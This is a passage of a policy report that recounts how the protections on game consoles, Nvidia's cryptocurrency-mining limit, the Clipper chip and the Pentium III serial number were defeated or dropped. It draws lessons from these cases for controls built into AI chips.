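The people who broke the first Xbox's protections mostly wanted to use it as a computer. Andrew Huang, who later helped decode Xerox's yellow dots, was a student when he opened one and saw that it was essentially a PC. On the podcast Darknet Diaries, he recalled how "ridiculous" it seemed that someone who had paid about $300 for the machine could not write a paper on it. Harrison and colleagues blame the failure on programming mistakes and poor decisions about where to save money. Microsoft had assumed that amateurs lacked the equipment to attack the design, and that nobody who had the equipment would want to. Sellers soon offered modchips, small add-on chips that bypass a console's checks,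 which buyers could install with little skill. Microsoft revised the console, but hackers defeated the revision too.

The Xbox 360 had a much better design, but weaknesses around the disc drive let people play copied games on it within months. Harrison and colleagues found that its final circuit boards corrected many earlier mistakes and resisted every known attack on the board. In March 2025, more than nineteen years after the console's launch, a hacker published an attack that also worked on those boards.

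Sony at first let PlayStation 3 owners install the Linux operating system, which gave hobbyists a lawful way to run their own programs. In January 2010 the American hacker George Hotz announced that he had partly defeated the console's security. Sony withdrew the Linux option in April, and by August sellers were offering a device that let the console play copied games. That winter, hackers obtained the private key Sony used to sign approved software, so anyone could sign programs and run them on consoles Sony had already sold. Many hackers blamed Sony for provoking them by removing Linux. The removal may well have brought more people into the effort, but Hotz made his announcement before it.

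Nintendo built the Switch around a Tegra processor from Nvidia, now the leading maker of AI chips. In April 2018 the researcher Katherine Temkin disclosed a flaw in the processor's boot ROM. SiliconANGLE (2018) reported that the manufacturer could make small corrections in the factory but none after a device had left it. The flaw was not specific to Nintendo. According to *CVE-2018-6242 Detail* in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), it affects some Tegra processors released before 2016, and an attacker needs physical access to exploit it.

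Nintendo had sold about 18 million Switches by the end of March 2018 and began shipping corrected ones within months. It has now sold more than 150 million in all, so most owners never had a console with this flaw. By 2020 a group was selling devices that defeated the corrected consoles too, but the Switch became one of the best-selling consoles ever made. Piracy surely reduced game sales, though nobody can say by how much.

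The PlayStation 5's copy protection depends heavily on firmware updates. Early jailbreaks worked only on old firmware, so Sony could protect new games by requiring a recent version. Then, in late September 2026, hackers released a jailbreak that worked on firmware as recent as July's, and only the latest version, about two weeks old, was safe. TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026) reported that most consoles then in shops were vulnerable because they had left the factory with older firmware.

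Reports disagree about whether the newest games run on consoles whose protections have been defeated. TechSpot wrote that *Marvel's Wolverine*, released that month, seemed to. Barker (2026), in *PS5 Jailbreaks Are Escalating at an Unprecedented Pace*, wrote that the game needed newer firmware and could not yet run on them. Barker also described hobbyists rushing to buy consoles with suitable firmware. On 20 October, Schmurz (2026), in *PS5 : une nouvelle faille aurait déjà contourné les protections de Sony*, reported that a developer had announced another way to defeat the protections but had not released it.

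### Microsoft's price for a defeat

Xbox One resisted hackers so much longer than the others partly because Microsoft began with a different idea of the attacker. Tony Chen (2019), one of the engineers responsible for the console's security, said in his talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* that hackers had modified every earlier console to enable piracy. He believed that Xbox One and Sony's PlayStation 4 were the first exceptions, having lasted nearly six years. He overstated the PlayStation 4's record, because hackers had already defeated some of its older firmware.

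A console's designers must treat the owner as the attacker, whereas PC security normally protects the owner from outsiders. Microsoft therefore decided to trust only the main processor, according to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), an attendee's account of a similar talk by Chen. It assumed that an owner could read or alter everything else, including the memory, the disc drive and the connections between chips.

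Microsoft also required that defeating the console's protection cost more than ten games, or about $600, because an owner who must spend more than that to pirate games might as well buy them. Microsoft could treat the processor as the trusted part because attacking the inside of a chip is so expensive. Harrison and colleagues note that the features an attacker must alter on a circuit board are between a hundred and a million times larger than those inside a chip. Microsoft accepted that a laboratory with the right equipment might succeed, since no one would pay for that to save the price of a few games.

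Microsoft's target makes most sense as a minimum for c in the class-break cost formula, F + cN, where c is the cost of defeating each additional console. F is the cost of finding the flaw, and a maker cannot rely on it to deter anyone because enthusiasts often do that work in their spare time.

The designers also limited what a successful attacker would gain. According to RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), a conference abstract, the layers of software had separate protections, and the keys changed between versions. Defeating one version therefore did not unlock later updates or games. Only the boot ROM lacked this fallback, so Microsoft kept it small and gave it extra defences.

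In March 2026, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented the first public attack to fully defeat the Xbox One's protections, at the RE//verse conference in Orlando. Pure Xbox's *The day has finally arrived* (2026) reports that the attack works only on the 2013 model, not the later One S and One X, and that no update can block it. The attack requires difficult physical work on each console, so few owners are likely to try it. In 2024, hackers had run unapproved code in one part of the system, but they did not gain control of the start-up chain, and Microsoft blocked their method with an update.

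### Accounts, updates and bans

Console makers have a second layer of protection on their own servers, which a console's owner cannot open or modify. When a console goes online, it identifies itself with a device key and the player signs in to an account. The maker can then refuse service to a console with old firmware, or ban one that shows signs of tampering. The ban can come months after the tampering, once the maker has learned to recognise a new bypass device.

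In November 2009 Microsoft banned many modified Xbox 360s from its online service, with press estimates as high as a million. The consoles still worked, but their owners could no longer play against other people online, which for many was the main reason to own one. Owners who avoid updates to keep a jailbreak working face a similar loss. Harper (2026), in *A New PS5 Jailbreak Is Here*, told PlayStation 5 owners to think twice about the September jailbreak if they wanted to play *Grand Theft Auto VI*.

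Barr's *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (2026) argues that the vast majority of players lack the time or patience to break a console's protections and just want a convenient way to play. A maker can therefore keep most of its customers even if skilled hackers break those protections.

Bans can also penalise the wrong person, because they apply to the device rather than to whoever modified it. In 2025 some people who bought a used Switch 2 found that Nintendo had already banned it from online services for something a previous owner had done. A buyer of used AI chips could have the same problem, with far more money at stake.

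An AI data centre depends much less on the chip maker's servers. Its owner can train a model on thousands of chips without connecting any of them to the internet, and a smuggler has good reason to keep them offline. Bans would matter only if the chips had to contact those servers to keep working, for example to renew a licence.

### Legal action against sellers

Console makers have mostly used anti-circumvention law against people who sell or publish bypass tools, but American law also restricts owners. Hawking (2026), in *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation*, notes that the current exemptions cover smartphones, smart televisions and routers but not consoles in general. Owners may bypass a console's protection only to repair or replace its optical drive, and must restore the protection afterwards.

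The best-known criminal case concerned Team Xecuter, a group that sold bypass devices for the Switch and other consoles. In February 2022 a court in Seattle sentenced one member, a Canadian named Gary Bowser, to 40 months in prison and ordered him to pay Nintendo $4.5 million. He had already agreed to pay another $10 million in Nintendo's civil suit. Prosecutors had also charged two other men, one French and one Chinese, but neither had appeared in court by then. Nintendo has also won $2 million settlements from each of two smaller American sellers, Uberchips and Modded Hardware.

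Like the film studios, Sony failed to withdraw information that was already public. It sued Hotz in January 2011 after he published a PlayStation 3 key. He settled within months and accepted a permanent ban on hacking Sony's products, but by then the key had spread widely online.

Courts outside the United States have sometimes been more sympathetic to modchip sellers. In 2005 the High Court of Australia ruled for Eddy Stevens, who had sold modchips for the first PlayStation, because Sony's check stopped copied games from running but did not prevent copying. The Australian Parliament changed the law the following year. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a dispute between Nintendo and an Italian seller, PC Box, that the law protects only restrictions proportionate to their purpose. It told national courts to consider whether a less restrictive method would work and what people used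 the devices for. An on-chip control that blocked much lawful work might have to meet a similar test in Europe.

### Whether every design falls in the end

Hackers have now publicly defeated every console in the table, which supports the view that no design survives, but the time each one held ranges from half a year to more than twelve years. Microsoft stopped making Xbox One consoles by the end of 2020, over five years before Gaasedelen's talk, and had replaced the affected 2013 model even earlier. The protection served Microsoft's purposes because it lasted through the years when piracy would have cost the most, and its defeat came too late to matter much commercially.

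The Xbox One is a single case, and its security may have held for reasons besides good design. The console sold far fewer units than the PlayStation 4, and many of its games were also available on PCs, so pirates had less to gain. Microsoft also let hobbyists switch an ordinary Xbox One into developer mode to run their own programs, which removed the motive that had driven Huang. The design probably still deserves much of the credit, because the Xbox 360 had also attracted determined attackers and its security lasted only months.

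Newer consoles may not resist hacking for as long. Hawking and Barr both connect the recent surge in console hacking to AI tools, although Hawking says this is a guess for the PlayStation 5. Hackers used to need months to get around each update. If AI cuts that to hours, as Hawking fears, updates will provide very little protection, and a flawless boot ROM will matter even more.

### Pirates and states

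Microsoft could set its threshold at $600 because it knew roughly what an owner stood to gain. The gain from an AI chip is much larger. Suppose a smuggler has 10,000 chips worth $30,000 each, and a control makes them useless. It would be worth spending up to $300 million to defeat that control, which is half a million times Microsoft's threshold. Even if defeating it took $1,000 of skilled work on every chip, that would add only about 3 per cent to the chips' cost. The need for delicate work protects most Xbox Ones, but it would hardly slow this smuggler down.

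Designers of AI chip controls have begun to plan for such opponents. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) assumes a covert project with a budget of about $1 billion, and treats a state with physical access to the chips as a harder case. A state may have people inside the companies that design or manufacture chips, and may know of unpublished weaknesses in encryption. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats a hidden weakness inserted during design or manufacture as a more serious threat than a laboratory attack, because the weakness could affect an entire production run.

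The protection proposed in that paper does not have to be perfect. For companies and non-state groups, the goal is to make evasion cost more than compliance, which is close to Microsoft's aim. For states, the proposal relies on making tampering detectable, through inspections or mismatches in official records. This is sensible, but it requires inspectors to have access to the chips, which a government that has smuggled them in will not give.

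States also behave differently from hackers after they break a control. Hackers usually publish their methods because they want recognition or customers, and the maker can then start work on a repair or a new model. A state that defeated an AI chip would have good reason to keep the method secret. The maker might go on trusting the control for years, and the chips' attestations would still look valid.

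## Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, 2021 to 2022

In 2021, Nvidia tried to slow cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards for PC gaming while leaving games and everything else at full speed. Unlike games consoles, which run only programs their makers have approved, these cards run whatever the owner installs. The limit therefore had to identify a single kind of computation on hardware that can do almost any, which makes this the closest of the older cases to a usage limit on an AI chip.

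### Why gamers could not buy cards

A cryptocurrency's users keep a shared record of payments. Until September 2022, miners added new entries to the record for Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency. Their computers raced to solve a puzzle by trial and error, and the winner earned new currency. Bitcoin miners need specialised chips to make a profit, but Ethereum's designers meant people to mine it with general-purpose graphics processors (George, Han and Salvo, 2026, *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries*). A graphics card's hash rate is the number of guesses it makes each second, so a card with half the hash rate earns about half as much.

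Miners and gamers therefore wanted the same cards when Ethereum's price soared in early 2021. An RTX 3090, Nvidia's flagship gaming card, could earn about $15 a day (Smith and Cutress, 2021, *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*). Professional miners bought cards by the pallet, sometimes straight from distributors. The market research firm Jon Peddie Research estimated that miners took about 700,000 cards in the first quarter of 2021, roughly a quarter of those sold. Cards were also scarce because the pandemic had increased demand for them and a worldwide chip shortage held back production.

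Nvidia was selling every card it could make, so it lost no immediate sales when a card went to a miner instead of a gamer. It publicly spoke of loyalty to gamers, but it also had a commercial reason to prefer them. Miners sell their cards when mining becomes unprofitable, and those used cards compete with new ones. The previous boom had ended in 2018 with a glut of used cards.

### How Lite Hash Rate worked

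Nvidia announced the limit on 18 February 2021, a week before its new RTX 3060 card went on sale. Writing for the company in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) said that the card's driver, the software a computer uses to operate the card, would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about half. Nvidia later called the limit Lite Hash Rate (LHR).

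An owner can replace a driver, so Nvidia tied its driver to the hardware. Nvidia spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo described a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware that would prevent anyone from removing the limit, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia beta driver removes GeForce RTX 3060 crypto mining limiter*. The card checked signatures, much as a console does, and rejected altered drivers.

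Ethereum mining was unusually easy to detect because it consists almost entirely of reading from random places in memory. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060*, judged this pattern easy to distinguish from games and even from other heavy computation, and had not seen anything else trigger the limit. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 3080 Ti, 3060 LHR Tested in Cryptomining Workloads* (2021) describes a test in which a revised RTX 3060 mined at about 21 million guesses a second, roughly half its unrestricted speed, and ran games as fast as before. The limit caused few false alarms, which are the main obstacle to detecting gun parts in 3D printers.

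### From launch to full defeat

Nvidia itself broke the limit within three weeks. In March 2021 it sent software developers and volunteer testers a trial driver that lacked part of the limiting code, and RTX 3060 cards with that driver mined at full speed. Nvidia admitted that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). It withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it, and the cards would accept it indefinitely because it carried a genuine Nvidia signature. The damage was limited because some other checks still worked and the driver ran only on Windows, while large mining operations preferred Linux.

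In May, Nvidia repaired the limit, but only on new cards, by giving them firmware that refused any driver older than a set version. The Xbox 360 had a similar safeguard against old software. Nvidia also extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Wuebbling promised in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that product listings and boxes would carry the LHR label, so buyers would know these models were limited. Nvidia left the RTX 3090 unrestricted because its $1,500 list price made it less attractive to miners.

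By August 2021, mining software could run the limited cards at about 70 per cent of their full mining speed. Some programs also let miners use the remaining capacity to mine a second currency. Demand for a complete bypass was strong enough that somebody circulated a fake one containing malware.

In February 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network. It claimed to have taken a terabyte of data and threatened to publish it unless the company removed the mining limit with an update. Nvidia refused, and the group leaked the credentials of more than 71,000 employees, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia hackers leak employee credentials*. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major hacks, reports in its *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) that the group then offered to sell a bypass for $1 million plus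 a share of the proceeds. Nobody knows whether anyone paid or whether the bypass worked.

The limit effectively ended on 8 May 2022, when NiceHash, a mining software company, announced that it had restored full speed on nearly all the limited cards (TechPowerUp, *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*, 2022). Tom's Hardware tested the claim on an RTX 3080 Ti, whose speed rose from 77 million guesses a second to about 108 million (*Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*). NiceHash could not at first unlock two newer models with a revised limit, but it later recovered 90 per cent of their speed. Nobody has shown that the stolen files helped.

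The revised limit had lasted almost a year, and for about nine months of that time it had reduced miners' speed by 30 per cent rather than half. On 15 September 2022 Ethereum switched to a method of confirming payments that needs no mining. Soon afterwards Nvidia reportedly removed the limit in a driver update without mentioning the change in the release notes, while trying to clear unsold cards (TechPowerUp).

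### Whether the limit changed prices or supply

The most favourable evidence for the limit dates from early June 2021, when the newly limited cards had just reached shops. Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023), a collection of price surveys from several years, compared eBay resale prices with those of a month earlier. The three models that Nvidia had just switched to limited versions fell by between 8.5 and 12.6 per cent. The unrestricted RTX 3090 fell by 4.4 per cent, and four unrestricted AMD cards fell by 4.6 per cent on average. A simple comparison with the AMD cards would suggest that the limit lowered prices by about six percentage points.

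That is probably too generous, because Ethereum had lost almost a fifth of its value in a single week of May. *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns* (Wilson, 2022) studied daily resale prices over the next three months. When Ethereum rose or fell by 1 per cent, the resale price of the RTX 3080 moved by about 0.22 per cent in the same direction and that of the RTX 3060 Ti by 0.19 per cent. The RTX 3090 and 3070 showed no significant link. At those rates, a 20 per cent drop in Ethereum would lower the prices of the RTX 3080 and 3060 Ti by about 4 per cent with or without a limit. It would not explain the fall in the price of the RTX 3070, so the limit may have had some effect.

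Other events in the same weeks make it impossible to say how much. China, where more than half the world's Bitcoin mining had taken place, banned cryptocurrency mining in May 2021. Nvidia launched two more cards in June. The eBay averages also combine versions of each model with and without the limit, and eBay handled only about 1 per cent of cards sold.

The effect is hard to see over a longer period. The table combines the 2023 collection with an earlier survey, Tom's Hardware's *eBay Pricing for All GPUs Continues to Rise Due to Mining (Updated)*.

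| Card | Launch price | February 2021 | Early June 2021 | Mid-September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 | $699 | $1,593 | $1,978 | $1,672 |
| RTX 3070 | $499 | $940 | $1,300 | $1,213 |
| RTX 3060 Ti | $399 | $920 | $1,238 | $930 |

Four months after Nvidia extended the limit, buyers were still paying at least as much for graphics cards as they had in February, before any card had it. Miners were not responsible for the whole markup. The PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series X were useless for mining because they run only approved software, yet that September they were selling on eBay for about 60 per cent above their official prices.

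Prices returned to normal in 2022, while the limit was failing. When NiceHash fully defeated it in May, some cards were already selling at or below list price. Mining on an RTX 3080 Ti earned about $3.50 a day, so a new card would have taken nearly a year to pay for itself, and Ethereum was expected to end mining before then. The defeat therefore gave miners little reason to start buying again. In Fortune (2022), S.Y. Hsu, co-chief executive of the computer maker Asus, said the market had eased because demand from miners was falling. A news report collected in TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Ethereum* also credited the cryptocurrency crash and the end of Ethereum mining, and concluded that the limit had failed to improve matters.

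Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results* states that more than 80 per cent of the current-generation gaming cards the company shipped in the three months to the end of July 2021 had the limit. TechSpot's *Nvidia's quarterly revenue reaches an all-time high of $6.5 billion* took this to suggest that most cards had gone to gamers, but miners could buy cards with the limit too, and by August they could run them at 70 per cent of full speed. Nvidia told investors that mining's contribution to its gaming revenue was "difficult to quantify".

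### Separate cards for miners

Nvidia announced the limit on the same day as its Cryptocurrency Mining Processors (CMP), a line of cards with no display output. Smith noted that these cards sold for more than gaming cards, which fed a suspicion that Nvidia had crippled one product to sell another. Nvidia had already said that the CMP used chips that did not meet the standard for gaming cards, so making them did not reduce the supply for gamers.

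The suspicion is partly right, since Nvidia said it wanted to steer miners to the CMP. CMP cards also have no display outputs, so miners can't resell them to gamers when the boom ends, and Nvidia doesn't have to compete with them later. But if the main purpose was to sell mining cards, the plan did badly. Nvidia had expected CMP sales of $400 million in the quarter to July 2021 but sold $266 million worth, about 4 per cent of its total revenue, according to its *Earnings Call Transcript*. It then told investors to expect a "minimal contribution" from the line.

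Some readers of Smith's article suspected that Nvidia had released the March driver on purpose. They offered no evidence, and the company's later work on the limit counts against their suspicion. But they had noticed a conflict of interest, because Nvidia was paid for every card whether a miner or a gamer bought it. The maker of a location check or usage limit would have the same conflict if it profited from sales to the customers the control was meant to exclude.

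### Lessons for a limit on AI workloads

Nvidia's limit had to recognize Ethereum mining, which was easy because Ethereum's puzzle was public and fixed. A miner who switched to a different puzzle would have earned nothing, because the network would have rejected the answer. Even so, outsiders recovered about two-fifths of the lost speed within three months, and all of it on nearly every limited card within a year. AI training would be harder to recognize, because developers can change how they train a model whenever they like.

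The limit also slowed mining without preventing it. A miner needed two cards running at half speed to do the work of one unrestricted card, or about 1.4 cards running at 70 per cent. This raised the cost of mining, but many miners could afford the extra cards while Ethereum's price was high. A company or government that badly wants to train an AI model might likewise buy more chips, if it can get them.

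Owners of general-purpose chips can also switch them to similar tasks. George and colleagues found that when Ethereum ended mining, miners promptly switched their graphics cards to other currencies, which cancelled about 30 per cent of the expected electricity savings. The researchers expect the same difficulty in regulating AI, because its hardware is just as versatile. A limit that detected only one way of training a model would not stop people from using the chip to train models in other ways.

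The signature check worked correctly on the March driver, but Nvidia had signed the wrong file, a mistake that better cryptography would not have prevented. A maker of on-chip controls would have to guard against its own staff's mistakes, for example by requiring several people to approve each release and testing it against the control. Its chips would also need, from the day they are sold, a way to reject a bad release. Nvidia added a minimum driver version only after the accident, which was too late for the cards already in use.

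Lapsus$ showed that attackers can target the company instead of the chip. The Cyber Safety Review Board describes Lapsus$ as a loosely organised group that included several juveniles, and found that it did not rely on previously unknown software flaws. The files it released included two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, which identify a program as coming from a particular company. Criminals later used them to sign malware. Nvidia learned of the theft quickly because the group, unlike a state, wanted publicity.

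The group's asking price of $1 million is a rough guide to what a bypass was worth. In the formula for a class break, that price is F, the one-off cost, and the cost of applying the software to each extra card is close to zero. Spread over the 700,000 cards that miners bought in one quarter, $1 million comes to about $1.40 a card, which is less than a card earned in a day.

Nvidia developed the limit for consumer cards within about six months of the start of the boom and never claimed it could withstand a government. Its short life is a poor guide to how long a control on a data-centre chip would last. Such a control might hold for much longer if engineers spent years designing it, but the people who defeated Nvidia's limit were also much weaker than a state. Nvidia's own mistake and the break-in are more relevant, because even the best-designed chip depends on its maker's release procedures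 and office security.

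## The Clipper chip and the Pentium III serial number

Most people who bought Nvidia's limited cards wanted to play games, so the limit did not affect them. Buyers had more reason to refuse two American chips of the 1990s. The US government announced the Clipper chip in 1993 as a way to encrypt telephone calls while letting the police listen. Intel's Pentium III processor of 1999 carried a serial number that software could read. The public heard about both features before the products went on general sale, and neither feature lasted more than a few years.

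### How police could listen to a Clipper call

Clipper depended on key escrow, in which someone other than the user keeps a copy of the key to encrypted messages. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T when it built the first Clipper device, explains the process in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011).

1. The manufacturer, Mykotronx of California, gave each chip a serial number and a secret "unit key". Two government agencies each stored one part of the unit key.
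2. When a call began, the two telephones agreed on a session key, a secret number for that call only.
3. Each chip encrypted the session key with its unit key and added its serial number. It encrypted this package again with a key common to all Clipper chips, and sent it ahead of the conversation. The chip at the other end would not decrypt the call without a valid package.
4. Police with authority for a wiretap recorded the call and the package. They opened the package with the common key and read the serial number.
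5. They gave the serial number and proof of their legal authority to both agencies, and each agency released its part of the unit key. With the whole unit key the police could recover the session key, and with that the conversation.

The unit key was the exclusive-or of the two parts, meaning that each of its binary digits was 1 where the parts differed and 0 where they matched. If one agency held 0110 and the other 1011, the unit key would be 1101. If the split was random, an official who knew only 0110 learned nothing about the key, because every possible key was still equally likely. A corrupt employee at one agency therefore could not unlock anyone's calls alone.

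### A voluntary standard with one manufacturer

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls without giving anyone else a key. Blaze recalls that officials feared criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly drew up an alternative. AT&T agreed to switch to Clipper and recalled the original models. In return, the government promised to buy many of the Clipper models, which cost over $1,000 each.

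The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) put the planned purchase at "several thousand" devices, and the accompanying directive required the Attorney General to pay for them from a Justice Department fund of forfeited assets. Officials hoped government orders would make Clipper the normal choice for everyone else. But the device encrypted a call only if both parties had one, so a few thousand in government offices were of little use to a private buyer.

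The government adopted the technology as a federal standard in February 1994. The White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) named the two agencies that would hold the keys, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a division of the Treasury. It also allowed exports of Clipper products to most countries. The standard was voluntary, and the administration promised not to restrict other encryption within the United States.

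By then opposition was overwhelming. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history from a think tank that favours strong encryption, reports that NIST received 320 public comments on the plan, two of them favourable. People who write to a standards agency aren't typical of the public, but a CNN/TIME poll in March 1994 also found that 80 per cent of Americans opposed the chip. An electronic petition against it gathered more than 50,000 signatures. Twenty-six large computer companies criticised the plan's economics through a trade association that included AT&T.

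In mid-1994 Blaze disclosed a weakness in Clipper's design that let users keep its encryption while preventing the government from listening. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* correctly said that the flaw did not expose anyone's calls to eavesdroppers. It added that its researchers had always accepted that a determined user could bypass the access feature, but would more likely buy a different product. That was a reasonable answer to Blaze, but it conceded what critics had been saying since Clipper was announced. Senator Patrick Leahy, for example, doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code the government held the keys to.

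AT&T remained the only company to make a full Clipper product. The White House statements give the intended purchase but not the number eventually sold. The size of the private market is therefore uncertain, though it was evidently too small to attract a second manufacturer.

From 1996 the government proposed a version without the chip, in which trusted private firms would hold the keys. It offered companies temporary permission to export stronger encryption if they promised to build such a system into their products. More than fifty companies joined an alliance to develop one. Officials dropped the policy around the end of 1997 and in September 1999 removed nearly all limits on exporting retail encryption products.

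### A number that any program could read

Intel unveiled the Pentium III on 20 January 1999. Intel gave each processor a unique number during manufacture. One instruction let software read the number, and another blocked further reading until the computer restarted, according to Gladman's (1999) *Report on the Intel Pentium III Processor Serial Number Feature*, written for a British civil-liberties group.

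The serial number restricted nothing by itself, but Intel expected other companies to build services on it. Its vice-president Patrick Gelsinger announced that more than 30 had committed to doing so, according to MC Press Online's *Out of Blue*. A bank could refuse a transfer unless the request came from the customer's own PC, a large employer could keep track of its machines, and a software publisher could tie a program to one computer. Intel also described the number as groundwork for further security features it planned to add from 2000.

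Five days after the launch, privacy groups called a boycott and parodied Intel's advertising logo as "Big Brother Inside". Barry Steinhardt of the American Civil Liberties Union compared the number to a Social Security number and warned that "it will follow you through cyberspace", as quoted in ACLU's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside*. The same day, Intel said the number would be off by default and offered free software to switch it off on chips it had already shipped. CBS News' *Intel Bows To Privacy Concerns* reports that some critics found this inadequate. Gladman partly agreed, because he thought a software switch would restrain honest companies but not determined ones. He wanted manufacturers to supply PCs with the number disabled in firmware.

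The dispute continued after Intel's concession. Just before the chip went on sale, the Dutch magazine Computable reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, had prepared a formal complaint to the Federal Trade Commission. The Newtown Bee wrote that Arizona legislator Steve May planned a bill to ban the processor from the state. In March Intel admitted that some laptop versions of the older Pentium II had shipped with a working serial number. According to Oldfield (1999), in *Network*, the company had included the circuit to test its production line and learned of the mistake from a customer.

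In April 2000 the journalist Declan McCullagh reported in *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip* that Intel had left the serial number out of its next processor, codenamed Willamette. An unnamed source at Intel told him that the security gains were "not sufficient to overcome the bad rep". Intel's spokesman told The Register (*So farewell then, Intel PSN*, 2000) that privacy pressure was not the cause and that better technologies were emerging, but admitted when pressed that serial numbers had "an element of negativity" around them. Microsoft told the same reporter that it had never used the number and knew of no software company that had. Both explanations are probably true, since Intel might have kept the number if customers had used it or if nobody had objected to it.

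### Official reactions in Europe and China

The strongest official document in Europe was *Encryption and cryptosystems in electronic surveillance* (Leprévost, 1999), an advisory report that Franck Leprévost, a mathematician in Berlin, wrote for the European Parliament's technology-assessment office. He warned that companies could use the Pentium III serial number to track people, and that the number would be worthless for online commerce if anyone could copy it. He recommended that parliamentary committees ask the NSA and the FBI what part they had played in creating it. He also recommended that, if an independent study confirmed the risks, the committees consider legal measures to keep such processors out of computers meant for Europeans. He offered no evidence that either agency had been involved, and the Parliament did not adopt the report as its own view.

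China's information-industry ministry went further, telling Chinese computer makers to disable the serial number and saying that government machines with the processor should not connect directly to the internet. According to Tech Monitor, Intel spokesman Howard High replied that, as far as he knew, the company could still sell Pentium III systems to the Chinese government with the function disabled. Intel therefore seems to have kept its access to the Chinese market, though without the serial number enabled.

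Chinese suspicion of American processors outlasted the Pentium III serial number. Procurement guidelines from December 2023 steer Chinese government departments away from computers with foreign processors (Fortune, 2024), and in 2025 Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about possible hidden functions in its H20 chip. The 2023 guidelines are part of a long campaign for self-sufficiency, so Beijing would probably have issued them even if Intel had never added the serial number.

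### Five objections and the replies to them

People who opposed these chips often had little in common, and a change that satisfied one group did nothing for another.

Distrust of the state was strongest against Clipper. Its defenders said that it gave the police no new powers, since they would still need legal authority for each wiretap, and that neither escrow agency could release a whole key. Critics replied that both agencies belonged to the same government. They also doubted that the scheme would stay voluntary, because criminals could then avoid it. The White House's 1994 promise that it would may have been sincere, but the FBI had the most to gain from Clipper. EPIC's *Efforts to Ban Encryption in the 1990s* reports that documents the group later obtained show the FBI believed Clipper-type encryption had to be mandatory to work.

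Officials had a serious argument for lawful access, though the harm they feared was slow to arrive. Blaze cites official figures showing that police encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and that it never prevented them from getting the evidence. Those figures predate the spread of encrypted messaging on smartphones. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer in the early 1990s, argues that criminals and terrorists now use encryption much as the agency predicted.

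With the Pentium III, people mainly distrusted the vendor. Intel made more than 80 per cent of PC processors, so a serial number in its chips could become a universal identifier without any law. The Independent's *Network* relayed a report that Intel was helping to build websites open only to Pentium III machines. Gladman worried that people who replaced a PC would lose software they had paid for. He also objected that Intel had weighed the risks and benefits for its customers without consulting them, though he did not oppose a serial number in principle. Switching the number off by default did not address that objection.

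Security experts objected that Clipper's encryption method was secret and that the store of keys would be a tempting target for thieves and spies. The government let a panel of outside experts examine the method, and they found no significant risk of a shortcut to breaking it, but their review could not show that the agencies would keep the keys safe. Experts objected to Intel's number because it was not secret. Schneier (1999), in *Intel's Processor ID*, compared it to an identity card that a shopkeeper may not inspect, so he must accept whatever number the customer recites. Attestation would have met this objection, but the Pentium III could not do it. This flaw weakened Intel's best argument for the number, which was fraud prevention. Gladman allowed that the number could add a layer of protection, but he expected little from it while ordinary PCs were so insecure.

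Schneier saw one good use for the serial number, identifying stolen processors, but Intel had ruled that out. Thieves were hijacking lorries full of processors, and a public list of stolen serial numbers would have let any dealer check a chip before buying it.

Many buyers had nothing to gain from either technology. Clipper used expensive hardware for encryption that software was beginning to do almost for free, and Blaze thinks the market would have rejected it even if everyone had trusted the government. The Pentium III's serial number helped home users only if a bank or shop chose to use it, and hardly any seem to have done so.

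Lost exports were probably the main reason key escrow ended. Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven people from both sides of the dispute in 2021 for *A Milestone in Encryption Control*. Most of them thought the decisive argument was that foreigners would not buy American products if the US government held the keys. Bruce McConnell, who had co-chaired the White House's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor". American companies already had foreign competitors, as a trade association had counted 143 encryption products from outside the United States by 1993. In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow, and the European Commission rejected it outright.

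Baker reasonably replies that keys for products sold in Turkey could have stayed there, under Turkish courts, although nobody tried this at the time. Turkish buyers would still have had to believe that an American chip held no other copy of the key. Baker says no one examined the industry's claim closely, because "nobody relies on [the] NSA for market studies".

Kehl and colleagues instead call Blaze's discovery the "final death blow". It may have hastened the end of the Clipper chip itself, but the government pursued key escrow in other forms for three more years. None of the people Jarvis and Martin interviewed considered the flaw decisive. Eleven people's recollections 25 years later are weak evidence too, particularly as many of them had reputations to protect. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed with the majority and credited court rulings and public anger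 over privacy.

### Why less visible measures lasted

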